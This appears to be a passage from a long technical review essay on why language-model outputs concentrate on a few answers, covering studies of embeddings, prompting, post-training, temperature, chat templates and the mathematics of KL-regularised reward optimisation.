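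The same data suggest caution in using embeddings to decide whether two responses match. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a pair of responses sharing an idea had a higher cosine similarity than a pair with different ideas only about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The typical similarity between responses with different ideas also ranged from 0.33 to 0.81 across prompts, so a cut-off that works for one prompt can group all the answers to another prompt together.

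The evidence for agreement between models also needs a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar responses to a query came from about eight of the 25 models. If similarity didn't depend on which model wrote a response, those 50 would come from about 22 models. Nobody has measured the number for 25 writers who think differently. Human answers to the same prompts would provide much of the missing comparison, but when Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers, they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

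### Can a different prompt bring out other answers?

The shape of the distribution affects who can make outputs more diverse, since anyone can change a prompt but only developers can retrain a model. The original version of *Artificial Hivemind* concluded that the remedy lay in training, because similarity had stayed high even with min-p, a sampling method that Jiang and colleagues regarded as promoting diversity.

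Schaeffer (2026) attacked this conclusion in April in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, and the September re-analysis repeats the argument. Min-p has not been shown to increase diversity, so its failure to do so is not evidence about other methods. One failed method would not rule out the rest in any case, and the study did not test whether a change in training would work. Schaeffer says that Nguyen and colleagues, who proposed min-p, have added ratings they had left out and withdrawn their figures on how many people use it, but have kept their central claims.

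The criticism of the conclusion about training is fair. It weakens the experiment itself less, because the experiment also raised the temperature to 2, which flattened the probabilities regardless of min-p's merits.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five alternative prompts on the same 12 topics and 15 models to show that something other than training can help. One prompt asked for a creative metaphor, and another for an original, memorable one without clichés. A third suggested drawing on an unexpected domain. A fourth told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and the last told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something different.

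On most measures, all five prompts spread the embeddings out more than the plain request did, and the poet prompt usually had the largest effect. One measure applies the Shannon version of the effective number to the directions in which the embeddings vary. Under the poet prompt, it rose from 17.4 to 28.9 for the average model and from 43.7 to 120.2 for all the models together. The poet prompt's responses were about a quarter shorter, so longer answers can't explain the increase.

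More spread-out embeddings could just mean more varied wording, so they also labelled the ideas in responses to the plain prompt, the poet prompt and the prompt to avoid the usual choice. Among responses that fitted a counted idea, the most common idea's share clearly fell, from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent under both alternatives. But the effective number of ideas, again from Shannon entropy, rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0. That increase was not statistically significant, so there is no firm evidence that the alternative prompts produced more ideas.

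The count may have missed some new ideas. The share of responses that fitted no counted idea rose from 20 per cent to between 39 and 45 per cent. An idea still had to appear ten times in 100 responses to be counted, so forty new ideas that each appeared once would have been left out. The test could not have distinguished them from forty responses that the labelling model failed to classify. It also did not measure whether startling metaphors were good.

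Schaeffer and colleagues argue that prompting can work because the alternatives already appear under the plain prompt, but a new prompt can also bring out answers that never appeared before, because it changes the probabilities. For example, janus got a nearly even spread of answers by presenting a request for a random number as a Python session. A long tail under one prompt makes it more likely that another prompt will help, but prompting may still help without one.

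In October 2026, Jiang and colleagues revised their paper and dropped the strongest of the disputed wording. They now describe two prominent regions in a two-dimensional projection, with the weaver as the secondary one, and use the unrelated responses only as a guide to scale. They present sampling methods, alongside training, as an important part of the solution. They also acknowledge that the contrast between river and weaver may oversimplify the responses, and that embeddings may miss some creative variation. They still maintain that there is a pronounced effect within and between models, and the remaining gap in the similarity scores supports this. Even "secondary" overstates the weaver's rank, which was third in the older responses that Schaeffer and colleagues labelled and fourth in the newer ones.

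### A million poems

Rare answers are hard to study with 50 responses per model. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, collected 1.13 million poems from 16 models with public weights, about 70,000 from each. They combined 15 poetic forms, such as the haiku and the sonnet, with 248 subjects. For each combination, they had 19 models each write a request for a poem, so that the results would not depend on one person's wording. They then gave every request to all 16 models.

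The same words and phrases recurred very often considering how much the subjects varied. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40 per cent of its poems, and the smallest Ministral model, from the French company Mistral, used it in 65 per cent. Ministral models opened 16.8 per cent of their poems with "in twilight's hush". Many other common words and phrases were particular to one family of models. Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26 to 53 per cent of their poems, depending on the model, while no other model used it in more than 2 per cent. This counts against the idea that all models have the same attractors, at least at the level of words.

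Rhymes had the same lopsided distribution. Matthews and Hamilton counted pairs of rhyming words that ended lines no more than two lines apart. The most common 1 per cent of pairs made up between 31 and 50 per cent of all uses, depending on the model. Yet each model used between 9,817 and 20,077 different pairs. Someone who read a few dozen of these poems might conclude that the model knew only a handful of rhymes.

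For comparison, the top 1 per cent of pairs made up about 12 per cent of uses in a collection of published poems by people. The gap is large, but the comparison is rough. The human collection has only 1,442 poems, with a different mix of forms and subjects. Each model is also being compared with many poets at once, and published poets should be more inventive than most people.

The difference in size also matters, because a larger collection contains more rare pairs, so "the top 1 per cent" covers more pairs and can take a bigger share of the total. Suppose the second most common pair appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. With 1,000 different pairs, the top 1 per cent would make up 39 per cent of uses, and with 10,000 it would make up 53 per cent, although the pattern is the same. Drawing 1,442 poems from each model, with the same forms and subjects as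 the human ones, would give a fairer comparison. The models may well still be more repetitive, but probably by less than the gap between 12 per cent and 31 to 50 per cent suggests.

Each model answered each request only once, so the thousands of rare rhymes in the tail come from tens of thousands of different requests. A poem about prison and a poem about gardening will contain different words even if the model would write each one the same way every time. Some of the rarest words are also mistakes, such as "dimened" for "dimmed". The study shows that the models can produce much more than their favourites, but not that a single prompt has a long tail of good alternatives. It also used each model's default sampling settings, so it doesn't show what happens to the tail at low temperatures.

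### What a small sample would contain

Suppose one model had the shares that Schaeffer and colleagues found among the newer models' committed responses, with the river at 85.1 per cent. Ten samples would all be rivers about 20 per cent of the time, and a tester who saw them would naturally conclude that the model had no other answer. Otherwise, at least one alternative would appear, but which one would depend largely on chance. Ten samples would miss the pickpocket about 59 per cent of the time and the weaver about 67 per cent. Two people who ran the same test could easily report different "clusters" for the same model.

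One can try to correct for the answers that a sample misses. McCabe and colleagues describe a simple estimate of the total number of meanings, based on how many appear only once:

estimated number = k × n / (n − f₁)

Here n is the number of responses, k is the number of different meanings among them, and f₁ is the number of meanings that appear once. In the earlier example, a prompt has one answer at 70 per cent and thirty others at 1 per cent each. Ten responses will typically contain the main answer seven times and three of the rare ones once each. The estimate is then 4 × 10 / 7, or about 6, which is closer to the true number of 31 than the four that appeared, but still far too low. If every response is different, the formula divides by zero. McCabe and colleagues propose combining it with another estimator to address such weaknesses, but no formula can identify the missing answers.

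For a prompt like this one, most alternatives to the dominant answer are too rare to form a cluster in a modest sample, so the few-clusters assumption fails. But the rare answers can together make up 15 per cent or more of the responses, so it is also wrong to assume that the model has only one answer.

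## The case that narrower output is mostly intended

Repetition is a fault only if a model should give varied answers. In a comment on janus's 2022 post *Mysteries of mode collapse*, Paul Christiano questioned whether text-davinci-002 should. He argued that OpenAI wanted the model to do what the user asked as well as it could, not to sample from everything someone might plausibly write next. If one reply serves users best, a well-trained model will give it every time.

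### The model that is 80 per cent sure

Christiano gives the example of a model that is asked "Is X true?" and assigns 80 per cent probability to yes. A model that samples from possible texts would answer "Yes" 80 per cent of the time and "No" 20 per cent. In Christiano's view, the intended behaviour is to answer "Probably" every time.

A short calculation supports him. Suppose that the 80 per cent is accurate, and that the user asks once and believes the reply. A sampled answer is wrong 32 per cent of the time, split equally between "No" when the truth is yes and "Yes" when the truth is no. Always answering "Yes" is wrong only 20 per cent of the time. "Probably" is better still, because the user also learns how far to trust the answer. If "Yes" counts as a forecast of 100 per cent, "Probably" as 80 and "No" as zero, the average squared error is 0.32 for sampled answers and 0.20 for always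 answering "Yes". Always answering "Probably" has the lowest error, 0.16, even though the output never varies.

People who use base models usually lower the temperature or exclude unlikely tokens to get reasonable answers. Christiano considered this a workaround with its own problems and preferred to train a model that doesn't need it. He later described the loss of variety as intentional and agreed with janus that a higher temperature would not restore it.

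Christiano also listed cases where the loss of diversity does harm. A user may want to pick a favourite from several completions. In majority voting, software samples several chains of reasoning and keeps the most common final answer, which achieves nothing if every sample reasons the same way. Some people want a plausible continuation of a text, and the post-trained model wrote these much worse than the base model, even when asked. He thought OpenAI should offer both models.

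Another of his exceptions undermines the main example. He doubted that text-davinci-002 was competent enough to say "Probably", and expected it to say "Yes" every time. The user would then see no sign of doubt, even after sampling repeatedly, whereas a base model's token probabilities can at least show it. Methods such as semantic entropy, which treat disagreement between samples as a sign of error, would have no disagreement to measure. Uniform answers are therefore safe only if the model states its uncertainty.

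### Narrowing that nobody asked for

Christiano also pointed out that the usual training method can remove variety that people want. The reward model scores one response at a time, so its score can't depend on how often the model gives the same response to other users. Suppose three jokes score 0.90, 0.89 and 0.89. Telling the first joke every time earns an average of 0.90, while an even mix of the three earns 0.893. Training on these scores therefore rewards repetition, even if every user would rather have all three to choose from and the developers never intended that result. Christiano thought that training could still eventually produce a sensible random mix, but that it might need orders of magnitude more human judgements.

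The random numbers in janus's experiments look like a case of this. For someone who asks once for a number between 0 and 100, 97 is as good as any other. Repeated 97s are a problem only when many people ask, or when one person needs a series of numbers. Nothing about the user's goal makes 97 the best answer, so the "Probably" argument does not explain why the model favors it.

janus's post also has an example where narrower answers were worse answers. Riley Goodside, who was experimenting with GPT-3, had asked it to describe the shapes of letters and concluded that it had no idea what they looked like. The replies rearranged the same few parts, such as rectangles and straight or curved lines, and janus suspected that they came from text-davinci-002. When janus gave that model a prompt whose examples described each letter in a different way, it produced fairly accurate descriptions. The model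 had better answers available, and its habit had hidden them.

### What disappears after post-training

If post-training mostly removes bad answers, most of the variety it removes should be worthless. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) tested this in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* by comparing responses from before and after alignment, their word for post-training. They gave the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 a set of 434 short questions on controversial subjects and a set of 50 open-ended questions, such as who the greatest woman in history is. They drew five responses to each question at a temperature of 0.5, lower than in most studies of diversity.

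They first confirmed that the chat version repeated itself more. They dropped common words, reduced the rest to their stems, and divided the number of distinct words that two responses shared by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The average rose from 0.17 for the base version to 0.36 for the chat version on the controversial questions, and from 0.11 to 0.34 on the open-ended ones. But the responses had also become about eleven times as long on the controversial questions and nearly four times as long on the others. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated them much more helpful, with the average rating on the controversial questions rising from 2.21 to 4.78 out of 5.

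To find out what had gone missing, Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 score how much of the content of base responses was covered by a response from the chat version. GPT-4 also rated how helpful each base response was. On the 50 open-ended questions, the chat response covered most of the content of the helpful base responses, and the base responses it didn't cover tended to be poor. One of these was a block of formatted data that didn't answer the question.

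On the controversial questions, GPT-4 sorted each response into "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's responses took one side. The chat version presented both sides much more often, and did so more consistently across its five responses. This is similar to replacing a mixture of "Yes" and "No" with a constant "Probably". Lake and colleagues call it a move from distributional pluralism, where different samples express different views, to Overton pluralism, where one response covers the range of reasonable views.

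They also tried to get the base version to produce the chat version's answers by prompting alone. When the prompt included example answers and a summary of the chat response, the closest of five base responses was almost as similar to the chat response as two chat responses were to each other (0.33 against 0.34 on the open-ended questions). The summary gave away much of the answer, which made a close match easier. Still, the result suggests that post-training selects from what the base version could already write, as one would expect if post-training were a form of quality control.

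The study is good evidence that much of a small base model's variety is junk, but weaker evidence that nothing valuable was lost with it. If the base model gives an answer one time in fifty, a sample of five responses has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it, and a temperature of 0.5 makes most rare answers even rarer. GPT-4 is also a post-trained model, so it may rate an unusual answer as unhelpful because it is unusual.

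The explanation is also a poor fit for the study's results on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Its responses to the controversial questions were the most similar of any model's, with a score of 0.45, but they were only about a quarter as long as those of Llama 2's chat version. Packing more views into longer answers therefore can't account for much of that similarity. Lake and colleagues didn't sort GPT-3.5's responses by stance, so it isn't clear whether they presented both sides.

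All the models date from 2023, and the open ones, Llama 2 and Mistral, had only 7 billion parameters. Two later studies test parts of the explanation on newer models, though neither is a replication. Wright and colleagues counted separate claims, so a long answer got full credit for every view it covered, yet every model still scored below Google's search results. They had no base models for comparison, so their study can't show what post-training removed, but it suggests that longer answers don't fully make up for repetition.

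Schaeffer and colleagues found some responses that listed several metaphors for time, which shows the same merging in a creative task, although most responses gave only the river. A list can include several metaphors in one response, as a balanced answer includes several views on a controversy, but this is much less practical for stories or long poems.

If post-training had removed only poor answers, restoring variety should make the output worse. *Verbalized Sampling* (2026) describes a prompt that asks for several responses at once, each with its probability. In creative writing, this prompt increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over a direct request, without reducing safety or factual accuracy. This suggests that safety and accuracy didn't require so much repetition, but it doesn't show that the extra poems were worth reading, because a poem can be safe and accurate without being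 good.

### People as the standard

Researchers in psychology and political science have proposed using language models in place of people in surveys and experiments. A single best answer is useless here, because the aim is to reproduce the differences within a population. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) measures how far models fall short of this and includes a human baseline, which *Artificial Hivemind* lacks.

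Murthy and colleagues tested five pairs of open models with 7 billion parameters. One model in each pair was trained on preferences, which in most cases came from another AI system, and the other was not. They call these models aligned and non-aligned, but four of the five non-aligned models had already been instruction-tuned. The comparison therefore concerns preference learning more than post-training as a whole.

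In Murthy and colleagues' first task, each real or simulated person named the colour that goes best with a word, such as "chalk" or "obligation", and answered twice for each of 199 words. The score measures how much further apart different people's answers are than one person's two answers. It is near zero if everyone draws on the same associations, and higher if people's associations differ. Real people scored 15.82, and every model scored well below that.

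The second task was to judge which of two things is more like a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. The words were the names of ten animals and ten American politicians. The other nine words in a category form 36 pairs, so each person's view of a finch was recorded as a string of 36 choices. Murthy and colleagues then estimated whether the strings for a word reflected one shared concept or several.

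They used a Chinese Restaurant Process, a statistical model that doesn't fix the number of groups in advance. One imagines customers who enter a restaurant one at a time and either join an occupied table or start a new one. Before the model considers anyone's answers, the probabilities are

P(join table k) = nₖ / (n + α)

P(start a new table) = α / (n + α)

Here n is the number of people already seated, nₖ is the number at table k, and α is a constant that sets how readily new tables form. If α is 1 and nine people are seated, the tenth has a 10 per cent chance of starting a new table. The model then adjusts these probabilities according to how well the newcomer's choices match those at each table. After many rounds of reseating, it gives the probability that a word has more than one table, meaning that the population has more than one concept for it. Newcomers are more likely to join large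 tables, so the method tends to find few groups unless the answers clearly differ.

Among people, the average probability of more than one concept was 0.69 for politicians and 0.43 for animals. Most models scored far lower, and the few that reached the human level were all non-aligned. In a regression, preference learning lowered the probability by about 0.08 and the colour score by about 0.5. The colour effect is small compared with the human score of 15.82 if the regression used raw scores. Google's Gemma models were an exception to the general pattern. Murthy and colleagues also dropped two non-aligned models from the colour task and one from the concept task because of invalid answers, which left three complete pairs in the first and four in the second.

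Preference learning seems to have reduced diversity, but most models would have been far less diverse than people even without it. People's answers varied more about politicians than about animals, but the models' answers generally did not. Murthy and colleagues speculate that alignment particularly targets political concepts.

Raising the temperature from each model's default, which was between 0.7 and 1.0, to 1.5 and 2.0 helped very little. In the colour task the estimated effect of temperature was about a third of the effect of changing the prompt, and in the similarity task it was slightly negative. Higher temperatures also tended to produce invalid answers.

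This result is unsurprising because, without a change of prompt, every simulated person is the same model with the same instructions. Two answers from one simulated person should therefore differ as much, on average, as answers from two simulated people, whatever the temperature. Raising the temperature can make each simulated person less consistent, but it can't give them different opinions. The study did not test temperatures below the defaults.

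A prompt can make the simulated people differ. Murthy and colleagues tried personas that specified race, gender, home town, age and occupation, and they also tried putting unrelated text or scrambled words before the question. The irrelevant text increased diversity more than the personas did, which suggests that much of the added variety was noise rather than distinct points of view. In *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (2025), a summary for Harvard's Kempner Institute, they urge caution about replacing human subjects with models.

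None of this contradicts Lake and colleagues. The similarity task told the model to reply with only one of the two options, so it couldn't explain that the answer depends on what "similar" means. A model can describe several views in a long response and still make the same choice every time it has to pick one. Such a model represents a population poorly but may still be a good assistant. If 70 per cent of people would choose the penguin, an assistant that always chooses the penguin agrees with people more often than one that picks the whale 30 per cent of the time.

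### When uniform answers are a merit

Whether uniform output is desirable therefore depends on the task. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) sorts tasks into four contexts by what people want from the output.

| Context | Aim | Value of uniform answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Correct answers and reliable reasoning | Usually a merit: every sample should name the same capital of France |
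| User-facing | Useful, engaging or original responses | Usually a fault: a brainstorm needs different ideas |
| Societal | Fair representation of people and cultures | A fault: characters in stories shouldn't all belong to the majority group |
| Safety | Reliable refusals and compliance with rules | A merit: a refusal shouldn't depend on the wording of a harmful request |

Even within one context, how much outputs should vary can depend on what is measured. Two programs can differ in every line and be equally good if they produce the same result. In a long conversation, people want responses that suit them, so responses should vary between users but stay consistent for each one. A company, however, may want its customer-service chatbot to give everyone the same answer.

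One request can also belong to several contexts. Dhingra's example is a person who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. Every response should give the same facts about drug interactions and avoid dangerous doses, but it should also offer a range of treatments. A similarity score for whole responses can't separate these parts. A high score might mean that the model reliably gives the same safety warning, or that it always recommends the same treatment.

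Dhingra agrees with Lake and colleagues that current models tend to put several perspectives into one response at the expense of variety between responses, but cites only their study and an earlier one as evidence. Dhingra does not test the framework experimentally or give a rule for settling conflicts between contexts. The framework is useful mainly for showing that training for one aim can damage another. Dhingra cites evidence that reward models trained for safety penalise African American English, an effect that developers would not consider a safety improvement.

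The framework also limits the claim that narrower output is mostly intended. Jiang and colleagues classified about two in five of the real queries they examined as open-ended requests for creative content. The "Probably" argument is convincing for factual questions and for controversies where one response can present every side. For creative requests, it needs evidence that the repeated answer is better than the ones it replaced, and the studies so far provide little.

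### Which distribution the outputs should match

Much of the disagreement is about what the model's output should achieve. Suppose 60 per cent of people would answer an open question with A, 30 per cent with B and 10 per cent with C. A model meant to satisfy the most users with one short answer should always say A. A model meant to simulate the population should give the answers in those proportions. A model meant to help someone explore the possibilities should give all three equally often, or list them in a single response. A model that always says A meets only the first of these standards, and measuring its output more precisely won't show which standard to use.

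Some of the dispute can be tested, however. For simulated surveys, model outputs could be compared with answers from many people to the same prompts, one from each person. These answers would also show whether the river is as popular with people as it is with models. But a pilot with crowd workers by Schaeffer and colleagues suggests that such data are getting harder to collect.

One could test the quality-control explanation by drawing hundreds of responses to the same creative prompts from a current model and its public base version, then asking people who don't know the source to rate the answers that became rare or disappeared. Low ratings would support the explanation, and ratings as high as those of the surviving answers would count against it. Human answers alone wouldn't show whether an assistant should repeat itself, because how often people give an answer doesn't show how good it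 is. The ratings Jiang and colleagues collected suggest the second result, since people gave many different responses similar scores, but the study didn't compare responses from before and after post-training.

Raters would also have to judge sets of responses, because someone who sees only one river metaphor may like it very much and can't tell that the other responses use rivers too. If people consistently preferred the varied sets, even when each response in them scored slightly lower on its own, then a reward model that scores single responses would train the language model toward something its users don't want.

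## Whether temperature or training causes the concentration

Training could cause the concentration if scoring one response at a time pulls a model toward repetition. Low temperature could too, because it concentrates the output of any model. Temperature rescales the probabilities a model already has, while training changes those probabilities. Holding one fixed while varying the other can separate their effects.

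### The limits of temperature

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, analyse an idealised case in which the usual temperature formula is applied to whole responses rather than to tokens. Temperature T then multiplies the log-odds between any two responses by 1/T. No temperature can therefore swap the ranks of two responses, and a response with zero probability stays at zero.

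The sum-of-squares version of the effective number of responses never falls as the temperature rises. Near zero temperature, it approaches the number of responses tied for most probable, which is normally one. At very high temperatures, it approaches the number of responses with nonzero probability. Adjusting the temperature can produce any level of diversity between these limits, but the answers can still be wrong.

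Skobelev and colleagues illustrate this with six answers. The model gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.12, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.02, while the target probabilities are 0.30, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.30. The effective number of answers is 3 for the model and 4 for the target. Raising the temperature to about 1.5 brings the model up to 4, but the sixth answer still has a probability below 0.05, compared with its target of 0.30.

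Temperature does not change how the model ranks possible next tokens, and this matters more than the upper limit on the number of distinct answers. Softmax never assigns a token a probability of exactly zero, so almost every string is possible, and the limit is astronomically high unless top-p or a similar rule has removed some answers. Rare answers go unseen mainly because people draw too few samples. Raising the temperature makes these answers more common, but it also makes nonsense more common, because the formula does not distinguish between the two.

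### When a lower temperature changes the leading idea

Lowering the temperature can change which idea is most likely even if the responses stay in the same order of probability. Suppose idea A has 60 wordings with a probability of 1 per cent each, and idea B has four with 10 per cent each. At a temperature of 1, A has a total probability of 60 per cent and B has 40 per cent. A temperature of 0.5 squares each wording's probability before normalising, so A's weight is 60 × 0.01² = 0.006 and B's is 4 × 0.1² = 0.04, which gives B 87 per cent.

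In practice, software applies temperature to one token at a time, which can give the opposite result. If the first token determines the idea and the later tokens only choose among equally likely wordings, a temperature of 0.5 increases A's lead from 60–40 to 69–31. The later choices stay even, so the number of wordings no longer affects A's share.

| Temperature | Share of idea B, whole responses | Share of idea B, token by token |
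|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 45% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 31% |
| 0.2 | over 99.9% | 12% |

Applying temperature at each token can change even the order of whole responses by probability. Each wording of B starts out ten times as common as each wording of A, but becomes less common below a temperature of about 0.15. The theorem that temperature preserves order therefore applies to each token draw but not to complete responses.

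If all 64 wordings began with different tokens, and each first token determined the rest, the two methods would agree. The effect of a low temperature therefore depends on where in the response the idea is determined. In a response that opens with "Time is a", roughly the next token determines the metaphor, which is close to the case where the first token does. In the earlier example, the model chooses the river 85 per cent of the time. If a single token determined that choice, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the river's share to about 99 per cent, and most of the less common metaphors would be missing from any modest sample.

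Test scores can shift for the same reason. *GYROval* (2026) cites a true/false example from Miller in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises the expected value from 2/3 to 3/4 and triples the variance, with no change to the model.

### Good tokens mixed with bad ones

Raising the temperature is not a good remedy for concentration because it does not mainly make good alternatives more likely. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 models and attributed this to two faults in their token probabilities, poor order calibration and poor shape calibration. A model has good order calibration if every valid next token is more probable than every invalid one. It has good shape calibration if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid responses that continue from it.

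One experiment tested whether a model's ranking of next tokens matches the quality of the stories they lead to. Qwen3.5-35B was asked for a story and stopped after the word "In". Each candidate for the next token was then forced in turn, the model completed the text greedily, and a language model graded the result out of ten. The token ranked 201st led to "In Obsidian City", and the story scored 10. The 208th gave "Ineeded to write a story, so I did", which scored 7. The 507th turned "In" into "Inebriated" and scored 10, while the 508th was a Chinese word and scored 5. Even the token ranked 35,007th began a good story, about Darth Vader's castle. Any cut-off by rank therefore either includes bad tokens or excludes good ones.

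Some of this mixing may come from the grader. Its labels agreed with human labels 80.9 per cent of the time when Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared them on 100 texts. Random labelling errors would make good and bad tokens look interleaved even if the model had ranked them perfectly. But "Ineeded" is clearly worse than "Inebriated" even without a grader, so the model's ranking does have a fault, though its size is uncertain.

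Small errors compound over a response. If a cut-off keeps 80 per cent of the valid continuations at each of 20 steps, only about 1 per cent of the valid responses remain reachable. A looser cut-off would keep more of them, but if it allowed a 1 per cent chance of sampling a bad token at each step, 18 per cent of responses would contain at least one. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove more generally that if enough steps force a choice between losing valid continuations and admitting bad tokens, any cut-off that makes nearly all responses valid can keep only an exponentially shrinking share of the valid ones.

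They also measured how much diversity a better filter could recover. They sampled the first two tokens from those the grader had passed, then let the model continue normally. The average cosine distance between responses was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best top-k setting (which keeps a fixed number of tokens), 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 with no filter. The scores varied by 0.11 to 0.15 from case to case, so the gain over top-k is not certain.

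The shape of a model's token distribution can limit diversity even when every valid token ranks above every invalid one. Suppose that each token is a fixed fraction as probable as the one ranked above it, so there is no extra drop in probability between the last valid token and the first invalid one. The probabilities must then fall steeply to keep the invalid tail small, and this steep fall also applies among the valid tokens. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that, as the tolerance for invalid responses shrinks to zero, each step with a real choice at least halves the fraction of valid responses that the model effectively uses. After ten such steps, that fraction is at most about a thousandth. Real distributions need not fall so regularly, and a cut-off can create the extra drop, so the theorem explains a pressure toward concentration but doesn't predict how much a real model's outputs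 will concentrate.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct name a random US state, using a filter that counted the valid tokens at each step and kept that many from the top of the model's ranking. With a suitable temperature, this gave full validity and full diversity. The model had therefore ranked the valid tokens first, and its only fault on this task was spreading the probability among them badly. The same filter fell short when the task was to generate random numbers that met a limit on their sum, so there the ranking was wrong as well.

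Equal probabilities are a fair standard for random states, but not for stories, because some stories are better than others. Still, both faults are already present at the default temperature of 1. Larger models did only slightly better. Banayeeanzade and colleagues leave open which stage of training causes the faults. Their examples include recent models. When asked for a random city, GPT-5.5 usually answered Valparaíso in Chile.

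### Measurements at low and high temperatures

A model can give many different responses to the same prompt at temperature zero, where one would expect only one. In a September 2025 experiment described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He of the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

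All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The server adds numbers in an order that depends on how many requests it is handling, and the resulting rounding differences can swap two tokens that are nearly tied. With software that fixes the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were the same. A test that counts distinct strings would report 80 answers in the first run, although a reader would probably consider them the same answer.

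*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes similar effects from changing the number or type of GPUs. In models that reason at length, an early rounding difference can grow into a different chain of thought, so the variation isn't always harmless. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that ChatGPT's programs were most alike at temperature 0, less alike at 0.5 and least alike at 1, though even at 0 they weren't always identical.

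In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) varied the temperature and the language in which a model reasons before answering open-ended questions, while keeping the final answers in English. They drew 15 answers to each of 100 questions and used a small trained model to judge which answers were equivalent. At a temperature of 0.6, the average number of distinct answers was as follows.

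| Model | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Hebrew | 15 languages, once each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.3 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.7 | 7.4 | 7.8 |

Four to six answers in fifteen is a narrow range, but not a collapse onto one. Xu and Zhang also varied the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 for Qwen3-8B, and higher settings produced more distinct answers. Mixing the languages at a temperature of 1.0 gave about as much variety as reasoning in English at 2.0. Changing what the model reads and writes before it answers can therefore increase variety as much as doubling the temperature. Reasoning in the other languages lowered the quality score, assigned by another language model, by only one or two points out of 100.

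On multiple-choice questions about culture, raising the temperature increased the diversity of answers less than mixing languages did. Xu and Zhang scored the spread of answers on a scale from 0 to 100, using one test of cultural knowledge and one of values. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 added 0.1 to 2.1 points on the knowledge test and changed the score on the values test by −1.0 to 7.8 points. Mixing languages added 4.4 to 8.8 points on the knowledge test and 10.3 to 21.0 on the values test. A multiple-choice answer is a single token, and if its probability is already close to one, a moderate rise in temperature can't change it much.

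### The effect of the chat format

Chat software wraps each request in a template, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Yun, An and colleagues (*The Price of Format*, 2025) sent models the bare request without this template, keeping each model's weights, the temperature (1) and top-p (0.9) the same. Across five post-trained models and nine tasks, output was less varied with the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. For one set of story openings, the template cut the average cosine distance between Llama-3-8B-Instruct's continuations from 0.38 to 0.19. When the researchers asked for a random piece of news 1,024 times, the answers with the template were overwhelmingly about science, while those without it ranged over sport, health and politics.

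Raising the temperature increased variety under both formats, but much less with the template. Nonsense markers in the same layout still narrowed the output, and so did plain labels for the user and the assistant.

Neither a low temperature nor a loss of knowledge can explain the gap, because the weights and settings are the same. Most likely, post-training teaches a narrow style of answering and the template triggers it. Yun and colleagues tested this by tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model without any template markers. If the markers alone caused the narrowing, this model's outputs should have been as varied as those of an ordinary tuned model with the template removed. This held for questions, but on two of the three story tasks the variety was closer to that of the templated model. Tuning therefore seems to narrow some kinds of output even without the markers.

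Responses were more varied without the template, but when a reward model picked the best of up to 32 responses, the templated version won more often at every sample size. A model without its template may partly go back to continuing text instead of answering, which would make its responses both more varied and less useful. Yun and colleagues therefore have good evidence that post-training narrows output, but much weaker evidence that this narrowing is undesirable.

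### Small differences in reward

The mathematics of training shows how strong the narrowing can be. In preference learning and reinforcement learning, developers usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the one from which training starts. The penalty is a constant, β, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log of the ratio between the new and the old probability of each response. The quantity to maximise is

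Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

where r(y) is the reward for response y, and π and π_ref are its probabilities under the trained and the reference model. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another must bring no gain. This requires r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to be the same for every response, and solving for π gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp( r(y) / β )

If two answers are equally likely in the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.2, training with β at 0.05 makes the better-scoring answer exp(4), or about 55, times as common as the other, a split of 98 to 2. With β at 0.2, the split would be 73 to 27, so the result depends heavily on a constant that users never see. If the difference in reward is only noise in the ratings, training with β at 0.05 still makes the model favor one answer 98% of the time.

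Lowering the temperature can't concentrate outputs on one of two equally likely answers, because rescaling leaves them equally likely. Even if the answers had started at 60 to 40, the temperature would have to be about 0.09 to match the effect of the difference in reward.

When two answers have the same reward, the optimum keeps the ratio between their probabilities from the reference model. A good answer that starts out ten times rarer than another stays ten times rarer. To become equally likely, it would need a reward higher by β ln 10, which is 0.115 here. Skobelev and colleagues cite a result by GX-Chen and colleagues that common reward structures produce concentrated optima in this way. The result holds for both directions of the KL divergence, so changing the direction of the penalty doesn't prevent the concentration. Skobelev and colleagues are more cautious, noting that whether the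 optimum is narrower than human responses depends on the reward, the reference model and the humans.

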